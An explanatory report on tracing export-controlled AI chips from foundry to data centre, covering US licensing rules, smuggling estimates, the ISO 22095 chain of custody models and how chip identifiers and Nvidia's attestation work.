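# Chain of custody and traceability for AI chips, from factory to data centre

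## How an AI chip gets from the factory to a data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for training AI models or for running them once trained. The United States places export controls on the most powerful of these chips, so exporters need a government licence to send them to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. Smugglers have still brought large numbers of them into China. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct an item's history, location and source from records. Chain of custody is the control of an item, and of the information about it, as it passes from one holder to the next. Both serve to show whether a particular chip stayed where the law allowed its seller to send it.

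### The rules on moving a controlled chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs and enforces the American controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The first controls on advanced computing chips date from 7 October 2022, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. The rules cover chips based on their performance, which BIS measures chiefly by total processing performance, a figure that combines how many operations a chip carries out per second with the precision of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, H100, H200 and B200 all exceed the threshold. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists controlled classes ranging from bare chips (classification number 3A090.a) to complete servers, so the rules still apply when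 someone builds a chip into a larger machine.

A licence is permission from BIS for a particular transaction. Some shipments that would otherwise need one can go ahead under a licence exception if they meet its conditions. BIS defines an export as a shipment out of the United States. BIS's *What is a reexport?* defines a re-export as a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in a chip's end use or end user within one country.

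Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place, holder or use that its authorisation does not allow. The original sale may have been lawful. If a Singaporean firm bought H100s in 2024, when the purchase needed no licence, and then shipped them to Shanghai without one, only the shipment to Shanghai was diversion.

American law applies to that second leg even if the chips were never in the United States. BIS counts certain foreign-made goods as subject to the EAR when they are the "direct product" of specified American technology or software. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the version of this rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide. A chip that goes straight from a plant in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia is therefore a re-export under American law.

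What needs a licence, and who can get one, changed twice in 2026. In January, with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applications to export chips of roughly the H200's power from the United States to China moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS kept the presumption for stronger chips and for re-exports. In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to carry a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller files certain reports. (The rule speaks of "SI" chips throughout, because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.)

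The November rule also covers remote use. A foreign data centre that begins to supply significant computing power to companies based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, now needs a licence. A chip can therefore be put to unauthorised use without being moved.

### One chip, many hands

Nvidia, like most designers of AI chips, has no chip factory. It sends its design to a foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry prints many copies of the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The foundry holds the wafer during this work, and the designer becomes its owner at the point set in the contract, commonly on delivery.

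Next, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into separate dies, joins each die to memory chips, encloses the assembly and tests it. The foundry may do this itself or leave it to a specialist, which typically holds chips that belong to the designer. Companies used to monitor a production run by sending employees to the plant, who then followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes that practice as expensive and prone to abuse, and it is hard to do with millions of chips.

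Under BIS rules, the first check on who is behind a chip comes before the chip has a buyer. Foundries and packagers must presume that an advanced logic chip falls into the controlled class and is meant for data centres if BIS has neither approved nor authorised its designer. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule left them fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

An electronics manufacturer then mounts the packaged chip on a circuit board, often alongside seven others. The manufacturer usually works to the designer's order, on parts the designer owns. A server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo fits the board into a server with ordinary processors, networking and power supplies. By this time the builder has usually bought the chips outright. From then on the chip travels inside a server, so someone counting crates at a port is counting servers rather than chips.

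*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several paths a sale to the final customer can take. Some customers buy directly from the designer and some from a server builder. Others buy through distributors, large wholesalers that rarely sell to end customers directly and work through resellers instead. Large distributors, such as Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, are few, while small resellers are numerous and spread around the world. At this stage, the company that owns a server often doesn't physically hold it. A reseller can buy a server and sell it on while it sits in someone else's warehouse, and the freight company that flies it across the Pacific holds it for days without owning it.

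In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave two reasons why the AI chip trade suits smugglers. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but the chips are made elsewhere, which makes it much harder for American law enforcement to notice a diversion or intervene. Each transaction on the way to the end user is also another opportunity to divert the goods.

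At the data centre, the company that runs the building has physical possession of the chip. The chip's owner may be a cloud company that rents floor space there or a finance firm that leases out the hardware. A customer who rents computing power over the internet uses the chip without owning or holding it, and may be in another country. The November rule therefore mentions the owner and the operator of a data centre separately. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out an inspection scheme in which an owner without physical access to a chip would have to arrange the inspection with the firm that had it.

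A chip may move again after it is installed. Its owner may resell it, and whether earlier sellers are responsible for what the new holder does depends largely on what they knew. Chips also need replacing when they break. CNAS estimated that about 5 percent of A100s in heavy data-centre use fail each year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 5,000 a year. A failed chip goes to a repair shop or back to the manufacturer, another chip takes its slot, and the inventory list is wrong unless someone corrects it. At the end of its life, the chip passes to a recycler, who may own it or may only be hired to destroy it.

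A delivery receipt shows who took possession of the chips and an invoice shows who became their owner, so neither can replace the other. This difference is central to the largest American chip-smuggling prosecution so far. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, summarises the indictment of several people connected with Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that a company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, that it could not store or use that many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The buyer on the invoices was a real company, and its purchases alone would have looked like ordinary sales.

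### Two meanings of chain of custody

The phrase "chain of custody" has two meanings in this field. In supply chains it means controlling goods, and the information about them, at each step from origin to final buyer. The international standard ISO 22095 uses it in this sense and sets out five models, which differ in how strictly a company must keep certified goods apart from others. Avellar and Grunewald have this sense in mind when they compare tracing a chip's paperwork to certifying sustainable commodities.

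In court, chain of custody has a narrower meaning. It means showing that an item produced as evidence is the one investigators seized, and that nobody has materially altered it since. This evidentiary custody starts only when an officer seizes a chip, whereas supply-chain custody covers every chip from the factory onward. A prosecutor may need supply-chain custody to show how a chip reached a place where it should not have been, and evidentiary custody to show that the chip produced in court is the same one.

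At each step of the route, an investigator needs to know where the chip has been, who held it, and whether it was diverted. The chip's locations and holders are not enough to establish diversion, which also depends on what the authorisation permitted. An H200 in Shanghai may have arrived under a licence, and an A100 there may have arrived before licences became necessary in October 2022. A chip outside China may also have been diverted. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's regional customers or could belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China.

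### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the total with statistical models. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate filings to trace likely pathways into China. These include purchases by universities, shipment through Southeast Asian countries, and a company already under American scrutiny that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

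In October 2023 CNAS expected smugglers to bring in hundreds of controlled chips that year, or plausibly the low thousands. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025) estimated the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers simulated two kinds of operation many times with different assumptions, using inputs from reported cases where data existed. In one, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server builders or chip makers, and re-export part of each purchase.

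As a rough check, CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock figures sellers gave implied around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the smuggling route. It measured chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. At the export end, it listed public allegations of diversion from 2024 and 2025, which covered twelve cases and about 157,000 chips, or about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to account for allegations that might be false or overstated, then increased it to account for undetected schemes. Its median guess was that a quarter of diverted computing power is discovered. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025.

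The estimate from the Chinese end was the number of dealers multiplied by the number of chips each might sell, plus an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The calculation used assumed ranges of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and, for most of the period, 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year. The result was about 700,000 chips.

Epoch AI averaged the two estimates to get its headline figure, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The combined estimate looks more precise than either of the two original estimates, whose ranges extend up to 1.6 million and 2.3 million, but Epoch AI acknowledges that this is partly because averaging two sets of simulated results narrows the range by itself.

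| Estimate | Period | Unit | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | chips | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | chips | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.1 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges for CNAS and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, come from Epoch AI's comparison. The medians are close once converted to the same units, but the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS work would affect all three.

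Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but doesn't name its source. Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips is the most likely match. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is closer, but it measures computing power rather than the number of chips.

Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips depend more on the share of smuggling assumed to stay hidden than on any other assumption. Indictments and journalism have exposed more than ten schemes, which Feldgoise told Tavenner set a minimum for the total. He added that it makes a big difference whether the hidden share is 50 percent or 90 percent. If the known schemes came to 200,000 chips, the total would be 400,000 with 50 percent hidden and 2 million with 90 percent hidden.

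Even the minimum is somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI says its sum of allegations is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because courts have not yet ruled on most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged computing power comes from two cases, the Super Micro prosecution and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports, but Nvidia's own check of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000, and Epoch AI accepts that none of them may have gone to China. It still thinks it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100-equivalents, which is reasonable given how much smuggling normally goes unnoticed.

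An inspector can't use any of these figures to check a particular chip in a rack. The models estimate a range of totals from the number of dealers, the size of orders and guesses about detection, and they neither use nor produce serial numbers. The same problem arises with a single company, Megaspeed. A shortfall of 50,000 chips is strong reason to ask questions, but identifying the missing chips would require a list of those that arrived and a list of those still there.

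The lack of identities also weakens the estimates. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that dealers in China had sold over $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in about three months, with Super Micro's servers prominent among them. Some of those servers may also appear in the indictment. Epoch AI could not work out how many, because neither the report nor the indictment links a sale in China to a particular server that left the factory.

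## What the ISO 22095 models can show about a chip

A licensed H100 and a smuggled one look exactly alike, and so do certified and ordinary timber. Sellers of timber, fish, palm oil and green electricity faced this problem before chip exporters did, and each trade developed its own rules and terms. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, brought the common methods together in ISO 22095, *Chain of custody* (2020). The standard defines the terms, describes five models and sets requirements for any company that takes part in one. It applies to all materials and products, so a chip scheme could use it.

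### What the standard requires

ISO devotes an annex to the difference between chain of custody and traceability, terms people often use interchangeably. Traceability lets someone follow a product's movements. Chain of custody makes a series of companies responsible for the product in turn, so that the last buyer gets what the sellers described. A company can run a chain of custody with very little traceability. For example, an electricity supplier can account for all the renewable power it sells without knowing which wind farm supplied which customer.

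ISO 22095 uses the term "specified characteristics" for the qualities that a chain of custody preserves. These can describe the product, such as its recycled content, or how it was produced, such as the absence of child labour. For a chip, the nearest equivalent is its authorisation, for example "exported to this operator under this licence". Authorisation fits the definition poorly because it depends on the chip's holder, place and use, whereas recycled fibre stays recycled whoever owns it. The standard also excludes services as final outputs, so it does not cover rented computing power.

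Most of the practical requirements concern bookkeeping and apply whichever model a company chooses. The company keeps purchase orders, invoices, delivery notes, stock records and the carrier's details. Its dispatch records name the customer and the batch or lot. It must be able to identify each transaction, protect the records from misuse and state who authorised any change of version. How long it keeps the records should depend partly on how long the product lasts. If every company between the foundry and the data centre kept these records truthfully, an investigator could list a consignment's successive owners and most of its carriers.

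Inventory balancing is the part of the standard closest to an export investigator's work. Within a set accounting period, the company records its opening stock, what it received, what it supplied and what remains, and reconciles these quantities. A reseller that started with no servers, received 500 and supplied 450 should have 50 in its warehouse.

For assurance, the company checks that the goods it receives match their specification. It assesses its suppliers and contractors at the start and at least once a year after that, and audits its own system at least once a year. If it can't cover every site, it may choose sites using a documented risk assessment. The assessor can be the company itself, a party with an interest in the goods, such as a customer, or an independent body. ISO requires the company to disclose which type it used, and notes that more independent assessments cost more.

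The company also remains responsible for its contractors, and its written agreements must give it access to their operations. In the chip trade, these contractors would include the warehouse, the repair shop and the firm that rents out data-centre space. An owner without physical access to its chips would at least have a contractual right to inspect them.

ISO says the standard cannot by itself support claims about a company's products, because having a chain of custody system doesn't determine what the products are like or how they were made. A reseller could follow ISO 22095 fully and still be selling diverted chips. A company making claims about its products needs further evidence, and ISO tells companies not to advertise conformity with the standard alone. *Chain of custody* (2020), BSI's British edition of the standard, includes a notice that compliance gives no immunity from legal obligations.

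### The five models

ISO ranks its models by how certain a buyer can be that the goods delivered physically have the claimed characteristic.

The strictest model is identity preserved. All the goods come from a single source, and every company along the way keeps them separate from other goods and identifiable as coming from that source. ISO's example is lamb from one farm. The model preserves the identity of the farm, not of each item, so the label is still true if a butcher swaps one leg of lamb for another from the same farm. Accountability Framework's *Identity preserved* (2022) also defines the term, for commodity supply chains, as goods that come from a single identifiable source and are kept physically separate from goods from all others. A scheme that followed every AI chip individually would therefore go beyond the strictest ISO model, although the standard doesn't forbid this.

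How much the model could establish about a chip depends on what counts as the source, which ISO allows to be a supplier, a manufacturer or a processor. If that is Nvidia, every H100 has the same source and the record is nearly useless. If it is one licensed exporter, the records would show where that exporter's consignment went and which companies held it. They would also show if the whole consignment was diverted, provided the companies filed honest papers. An investigator could only infer a single chip's route and holders from those of the consignment, and that inference is safe as long as nobody splits the consignment.

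The segregated model allows goods from several sources to mix, provided they all share the specified characteristic. ISO's example is clothing made entirely from recycled material, which may come from many suppliers. A chip warehouse using this model could accept only lawfully exported chips, from any distributor. Its records could support the claim that none of the stock had been diverted before it arrived. They couldn't show which distributor a particular chip had come through, so the record of its earlier locations and holders would be lost.

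Controlled blending mixes goods that have the characteristic with goods that don't, in a known proportion that holds for every part of the output. This works for liquids, since every glass from a carton of half apple, half pear juice is half apple, but a chip cannot be half licensed. The proportion could only describe a batch, and an investigator can't use a record that 96 percent of a batch has a licence to answer any of the three questions about a particular chip in it.

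Under mass balance, the proportion no longer has to hold in each output. ISO's example is a palm oil company that mixes 40 tonnes of certified oil with 60 tonnes of uncertified oil. It may then sell up to 40 tonnes as "mass balance certified", whatever a given drum contains. *New ISO Standards Bring Clarity to Chain of Custody* (2026), an ISO announcement reprinted in Quality Digest, explains that this model depends on accurate accounting of the quantities entering and leaving the system, not on physical segregation. Applied to chips, mass balance gives a total per company. It could show that a company had sold more licensed chips than it bought, but not the location, holder or status of any individual chip.

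In January 2026 ISO added detailed rules for this model. Part 2 of ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026) requires each company to keep its own mass balance within a defined boundary, which can be a process, a site, several sites or a transport operation. When goods pass from one company's custody to another's, the documents must go with them. Two of the rules would cause trouble for chips. A company whose boundary covers several sites can, under certain conditions, transfer credits between them without moving any goods, so its books may not show which site the goods are at. Outsourced work also stays inside the company's boundary and requires no transfer of documents, so a repair shop could have 200 chips without being recorded anywhere as their holder.

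The loosest model, book and claim, separates the records from the goods. A wind farm feeds power into the grid and receives certificates for it. A customer elsewhere buys the certificates and claims to use renewable power, although its electricity may come from a coal plant. Part 3 of ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026) calls these certificates "transferrable instruments with entitlement to claim" and sets rules for issuing, trading and retiring them. It repeats a warning from the 2020 standard that the model is unsuitable for some purposes, such as tracing the safety of food or medicines. The model would be a poor choice for chips, because if licences could be traded separately from chips, a licence could be in Singapore while its chip was in Shanghai, as can happen after diversion.

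The third addition of January 2026, the one-page Amendment 1 to ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), redraws the diagram that ranks the models and tightens the rule on when a company may make "item-based" claims. ISO uses this term for a claim that the goods a buyer receives themselves have the stated characteristics, whereas a "market-based" claim only requires the market as a whole to deliver them. An item-based claim about a crate of H100s would mean that every chip in the crate had a licence, but it would not identify the individual chips, which a chip scheme needs in order to track them.

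### Ten thousand chips and a swap

Suppose BIS licenses the export of 10,000 chips to one operator, and all 10,000 arrive. Later, 400 of them go to a buyer without authorisation, and 400 chips of the same model, from a different seller and never covered by the licence, replace them. The specified characteristic is "exported to this operator under this licence". The operator's books then depend on which chain of custody model it uses and whether it records the swap.

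| Model | Books if the operator records the swap | Books if it records nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | 9,600 chips from the licensed exporter; 400 from another source, which the operator must keep apart | 10,000 chips from the licensed exporter |
| Segregated | 9,600 licensed chips; 400 others, which the operator must keep apart | 10,000 licensed chips |
| Controlled blending | A batch of 10,000 chips, 96 percent licensed | A batch of 10,000 chips, 100 percent licensed |
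| Mass balance | Credits for 9,600 licensed chips, tied to no particular chip | Credits for 10,000 licensed chips |
| Book and claim | 10,000 certificates | 10,000 certificates |

The mass balance figure comes from a formula in the 2020 standard. The new credit balance is the old balance, plus the input multiplied by a conversion factor, minus the output. The conversion factor allows for losses in processing. In one of ISO's examples, 1.25 tonnes of material made from refined fat yield 1 tonne of ethylene, so the factor is 0.8. Chips are not processed in a data centre, so their factor is 1. The balance rises from 0 to 10,000 when the shipment arrives and falls to 9,600 when the 400 chips leave. The replacements earn no credit because they lack the characteristic. If the operator does not record the swap, the balance stays at 10,000.

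Counting the chips wouldn't expose the omission. Inventory balancing gives an expected stock of 10,000 (an opening stock of zero, plus 10,000 received, minus none supplied), and an auditor would count 10,000. If the operator had sold 400 chips and left the slots empty, the auditor would count 9,600 and have a shortfall to investigate. Reconciling quantities can therefore reveal that chips were removed, but not if someone has replaced them.

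Under book and claim, even an honest operator's records are useless here, because the certificates do not depend on where the chips are. Identity preserved has a similar weakness if the scheme names the chip designer as the source and its product as the characteristic. The 400 replacements come from the same designer, so the operator could record the swap in full and still correctly claim that all its chips come from a single source.

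A swap of this size might not look unusual either. At the failure rate CNAS estimated, a site with 10,000 chips would replace around 500 of them a year. An auditor who learned that 400 chips had left and 400 had arrived might assume they were a normal year's repairs. To tell a swap from repairs, the auditor would need to know which chips left and where they went.

A list of individual chips would show whether any had been swapped, but none of the five ISO 22095 models requires one. If the licence papers identified all 10,000 chips, by serial number or by a secret key inside each chip, and 400 had been swapped for others, an inspector could compare the list with the racks. The inspector would find 9,600 matches, 400 listed chips missing and 400 chips that aren't on the list.

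### Goods coming in and goods going out

Certification schemes mainly aim to stop uncertified goods, such as palm oil, from being passed off as certified, so their rules limit what a company may sell under the label. ISO requires control procedures that keep non-conforming goods out of the chain. In the mass balance model, it also requires a company's credit account to have a zero or positive balance at the end of each period.

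Export controls address the opposite risk, that the right goods will get out. In the palm oil trade, a positive balance is harmless. It means that the company bought more certified oil than it sold as certified, and the leftover credits eventually expire. With chips, a positive balance means that the company received licensed chips and has no sale to set against them. That is fine if the chips are in its racks, but they may be in China, and the mass balance rules do not require the company to account for them. It could let the last 400 credits expire and still comply on paper.

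The general rule on inventory balancing is more helpful, because it covers stock as well as sales. ISO requires only that outputs "relate appropriately" to inputs, which leaves the scheme's operator to set the tolerance. For chips, the operator would have to allow no surplus or shortfall, and require a document for each chip that failed, was returned to the maker or was scrapped.

### Companies that want to deceive

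ISO wrote the standard for companies that want customers to believe their claims. Its introduction describes manufacturers that wish to demonstrate compliance and consumers who need to trust product labels. The companies write their own records and, in many cases, assess themselves, with audits as the safeguard. This works reasonably well when most participants are honest and the usual failure is carelessness. But a company that smuggles chips profits from false records and controls the documents an auditor will ask to see.

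ISO requires companies to protect their records against malicious use and loss of integrity, and whoever sets a scheme's rules can require independent auditors and extra audits where the risk is higher. Certified commodities attract fraud too, but ISO's default of one audit a year, with some sites left out, suits a market where a false claim slowly damages a brand. The dealers in the *Financial Times* report sold their smuggled chips within months, so the chips and the company that bought them could both be gone before an annual audit.

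In the Super Micro prosecution, the supplier's records of purchase, sale and dispatch could have met every documentary requirement in ISO 22095, since it did sell servers to the company named on the invoices. The standard could have helped with the buyer's books. If most of the servers went on to China, as prosecutors allege, an independent auditor who reconciled the buyer's purchases with its stock would have had to ask where they were, which a buyer assessing itself would not have done.

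The models also apply only to companies that join a scheme. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory, and a broker that moves chips to Shanghai has no reason to sign up. Its suppliers could refuse to deal with anyone outside the scheme, which would make membership a condition of buying chips. The standard would then set the terms of membership, but the pressure to join would come from the suppliers.

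### What a chip scheme could borrow

The standard can still help a regulator, because it requires whoever designs a scheme to settle questions that proposals for tracking chips often leave vague. The designer must state which characteristic the scheme preserves, where each company's boundary lies, how often the books must balance and who checks them. ISO calls the body that makes these decisions the requirements setter, and the 2026 parts explicitly allow it to be a regulator. BIS could take this role and set the boundary at a single building and the balancing period at a month. ISO advises keeping that period as short as possible.

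The rule on combining models would apply to chips almost unchanged. Under this rule, a company may not use a stronger model than its supplier. In ISO's example of steel reinforcement bars, the mill mixes scrap and alloys under controlled blending. Every later company preserves the identity of the manufacturer, but the chain as a whole can still claim only controlled blending. Similarly, if a distributor pooled chips from several exporters without recording which chips came from which exporter, no later company could claim to know a chip's exporter from the custody records alone.

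Server builders commonly put eight chips into one server, so an auditor could use a conversion factor of eight to connect records that count chips with records that count servers. A builder that received 8,000 chips should have about 1,000 such servers, apart from failures it can document.

Book and claim is the least suitable model for the chips themselves, but it has some of the best rules for a chip registry, a central list of chip identities and their current holders. In ISO's version, a named recordkeeper tracks each certificate from issue through every change of owner to retirement. There may be several recordkeepers, provided the same unit cannot be traded on two platforms at once. If the United States and its allies each ran their own registry, they would need a similar rule to prevent one chip from having two lawful owners in two countries.

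A regulator that borrowed all this would still have to add the most important parts: an identity for each chip, zero tolerance for missing chips, a record of the physical holder as well as the owner, and auditors whom the audited company doesn't choose. The record of holders would have to include repairers and landlords whom ISO treats as part of the owner's own operation. The scheme would take its vocabulary and much of its bookkeeping from ISO 22095, but most of its power to detect diversion would come from the additions. Borrowing the name also carries some risk, because a certificate that mentions chain of custody sounds like proof that somebody has followed the chip, even though under mass balance nobody has.

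### Existing proposals for AI chips

No published scheme for tracking AI chips appears to use ISO 22095. The nearest link is Avellar and Grunewald's comparison with sustainable commodities. They propose that auditors trace a random sample of chips through the paperwork from manufacturer to final facility, because following every chip through so many companies and jurisdictions wouldn't be feasible. Although it covers only a sample, the method traces individual chips, so it requires more of the records than the identity preserved model does.

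Other proposals for tracking individual chips usually come from work on verifying agreements about AI training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a chain of custody that continues until a chip reaches its final owner, when its unique ID goes into a directory of chip owners that all the parties trust. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would have authorities track every new chip within its scope from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility. These schemes record where each chip ended up, while the strictest ISO model preserves information about the origin of a group of chips.

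*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a mechanism in which companies document the transfer and storage of components along the chip supply chain. It cites CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, for the definition of chain of custody.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody that records who is responsible for each chip and, if a chip is diverted, places the blame on the latest recorded holder. Random audits would test the register without checking every chip or seller. This deals with deception more directly than ISO does, because a company that passes on a chip without recording the transfer remains responsible for it. The company therefore has a reason to record transfers and choose its customers carefully. The scheme is weak when the latest holder has nothing to lose. A shell company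 can accept responsibility for 400 chips and then close, leaving no one to hold responsible unless the previous seller is answerable too.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring manufacturers to register high-performance chips at the point of production and accredited third parties to audit the facilities that house them. It warns that custody systems without routine and credible verification risk becoming symbolic. A chip scheme that adopted only ISO's bookkeeping would probably become symbolic too.

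The chip industry has its own standards body, SEMI, a trade association whose members include equipment makers and chip manufacturers. Its E142 standard already supports tracing a single device inside a company, and can link a shipped product to the parts the company received from its suppliers. SEMI also began drafting Document 6504, a specification for tracing devices between companies, which would record the chain of custody to guard against counterfeits. It then decided to build consensus among the industry and other standards bodies first.

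## Giving each chip an identity

An inspector can check a list of chips against the chips in a rack only if each chip has a unique identifier. A chip and the machine around it get several identifiers on the way to a data centre, usually each from a different company. The industry adopted most of them to find out why parts fail, so the companies that keep the records have had little reason to plan for a customer who lies.

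### From the wafer to the server

The foundry inscribes a code on each wafer. That code and a die's coordinates on the wafer identify the die. The die's position is no longer visible once the packaging plant cuts the wafer. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Plugging Gaps In The IC Supply Chain*, designers often store the code and coordinates in the die itself, in a small memory that can be written only once.

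The later identifiers belong to larger and larger objects, except for the device key. The device key is a secret cryptographic key that the factory places in the chip so that the chip can identify itself.

| Identifier | Who assigns it | What it is attached to | What the record must link it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer code and die coordinates | Foundry | The wafer, and often the die's own memory | The customer who ordered the wafer |
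| Package marking | Packaging plant | The outside of the package | The die or dies inside |
| Board serial number | Electronics manufacturer | The circuit board | The packages mounted on it |
| Server serial number | Server builder | The server | The board or boards inside |
| Device key and certificate | Chip designer | The die | The die coordinates or package marking |

The identifiers in this table require different levels of access to read. A customs officer can read the server's serial number without opening anything. The package markings are inside the server, usually under a heat sink, and the chip must be powered on to read a die's memory or test its key. Some suppliers sell marks meant to be easier to read or harder to copy. Aerocyonics makes a laser mark that a terahertz scanner can detect beneath a package's surface, and DUST Identity coats parts with diamond particles and recognises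 the pattern they form.

No identifier is readable everywhere, so the record has to link them. The best time to link two identifiers is when a company joins the parts that carry them, because its staff or machines can then read both. Mike McIntyre of Onto Innovation, which supplies inspection equipment to chip factories, told Semiconductor Engineering that clear "was" and "is" data at each step is enough to form the link. He was describing a single factory, where he saw no room for outside interference. An AI chip moves through several companies, and each has to pass its links to the next.

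The number of links grows quickly. For 1,000 servers with eight chips each, and one processor die per chip, the record needs 8,000 links from die to package, 8,000 from device key to die, 8,000 from package to board and 1,000 from board to server. That makes 25,000 entries, before anyone repairs a server. Chips that combine several dies need more. Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi (2026), in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, point out that designers increasingly put dies from several suppliers into one package, so a buyer has to trust a whole network of contributors. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's standards laboratory.)

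One missing link can make the rest useless to an investigator. Suppose an investigator buys a loose H100 from a dealer in Shenzhen and reads its package marking. If the links are complete, the investigator can trace the marking to a board, the board to a server, and the server to an invoice naming the buyer. If the server builder never recorded which board went into which server, the investigator can trace the chip no further than the builder. With complete links, Epoch AI could have checked whether the servers on sale in China were the ones in the Super Micro indictment.

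SEMI's E142, the standard for tracing a device inside one company, relies on maps of what sits where on a wafer, strip or tray. 3D InCites, a trade publication on chip packaging, reported work on extending it to circuit boards. When Semiconductor Engineering surveyed the field, most factories had used their identifiers only to sort dies by wafer, production lot or test result, and the publication expected links between companies to take time.

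### How a chip proves who it is

A device key allows a stronger check than a serial number printed on the package. In this check, called attestation, the powered-on chip sends a signed reply that a checker can verify against the maker's certificate.

The device key has a private half, which stays in the chip, and a public half, which can go to anyone. According to Edgeless Systems, a company that sells software for protecting data during processing, Nvidia burns a unique private key into each H100's fuses, which are permanent once set. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which is its signed statement that the key belongs to one of its chips.

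Nvidia's certificates form a chain. For its switch trays, which are networking equipment, Nvidia documents a root certificate, an intermediate certificate below it, and then a certificate level for each manufacturing facility that certifies individual devices. Anyone who trusts the root can therefore check any device beneath it.

An attestation then takes five steps:

1. The checker sends the chip a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
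2. The chip takes measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of its built-in software and security settings, and signs them together with the nonce.
3. The checker follows the chain of certificates up to Nvidia's root, and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
4. The checker uses the public key to verify the signature, and confirms that the nonce in the reply is the one it sent.
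5. The checker compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version of the software.

Let *s* be the private key, *p* the public key, *n* the nonce and *m* the measurements. The chip returns *n*, *m* and a signature σ = Sign(*s*, *n*, *m*), and the checker tests whether Verify(*p*, *n*, *m*, σ) is true. Without *s*, nobody can produce a valid σ in any practical amount of time. Because *n* is new each time, a recorded reply fails the check.

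A successful check shows that something with access to the private key answered after the checker sent the nonce, and that the software it reported matches an approved version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies protecting that key as the main security problem for schemes that rely on it.

Even if the key is well protected, the reply leaves out most of what an export investigator wants to know. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every statement that a verified reply can contain, including the chip's model and unique identifier, its software versions, the state of its certificate and whether its debugging functions are on. No field gives the chip's owner or its current or past locations, so replies from an H100 in Singapore and one in Shanghai would differ only in details such as their identifiers and software versions.

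Repeated checks also leave gaps in a chip's history. If a chip answers in March and again in June, the checker knows that its key worked on both dates, but the chip could have spent April in another country. A missing signal is also not proof of diversion. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and that some data centres have no outside internet connection.

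These gaps exist because Nvidia built attestation for customers who want to check that a rented chip is genuine and correctly configured before they send it private data. The company running the chip wants to pass the check, because otherwise it loses the customer. A smuggler's customer has no such incentive and can use an H100 without ever running attestation.

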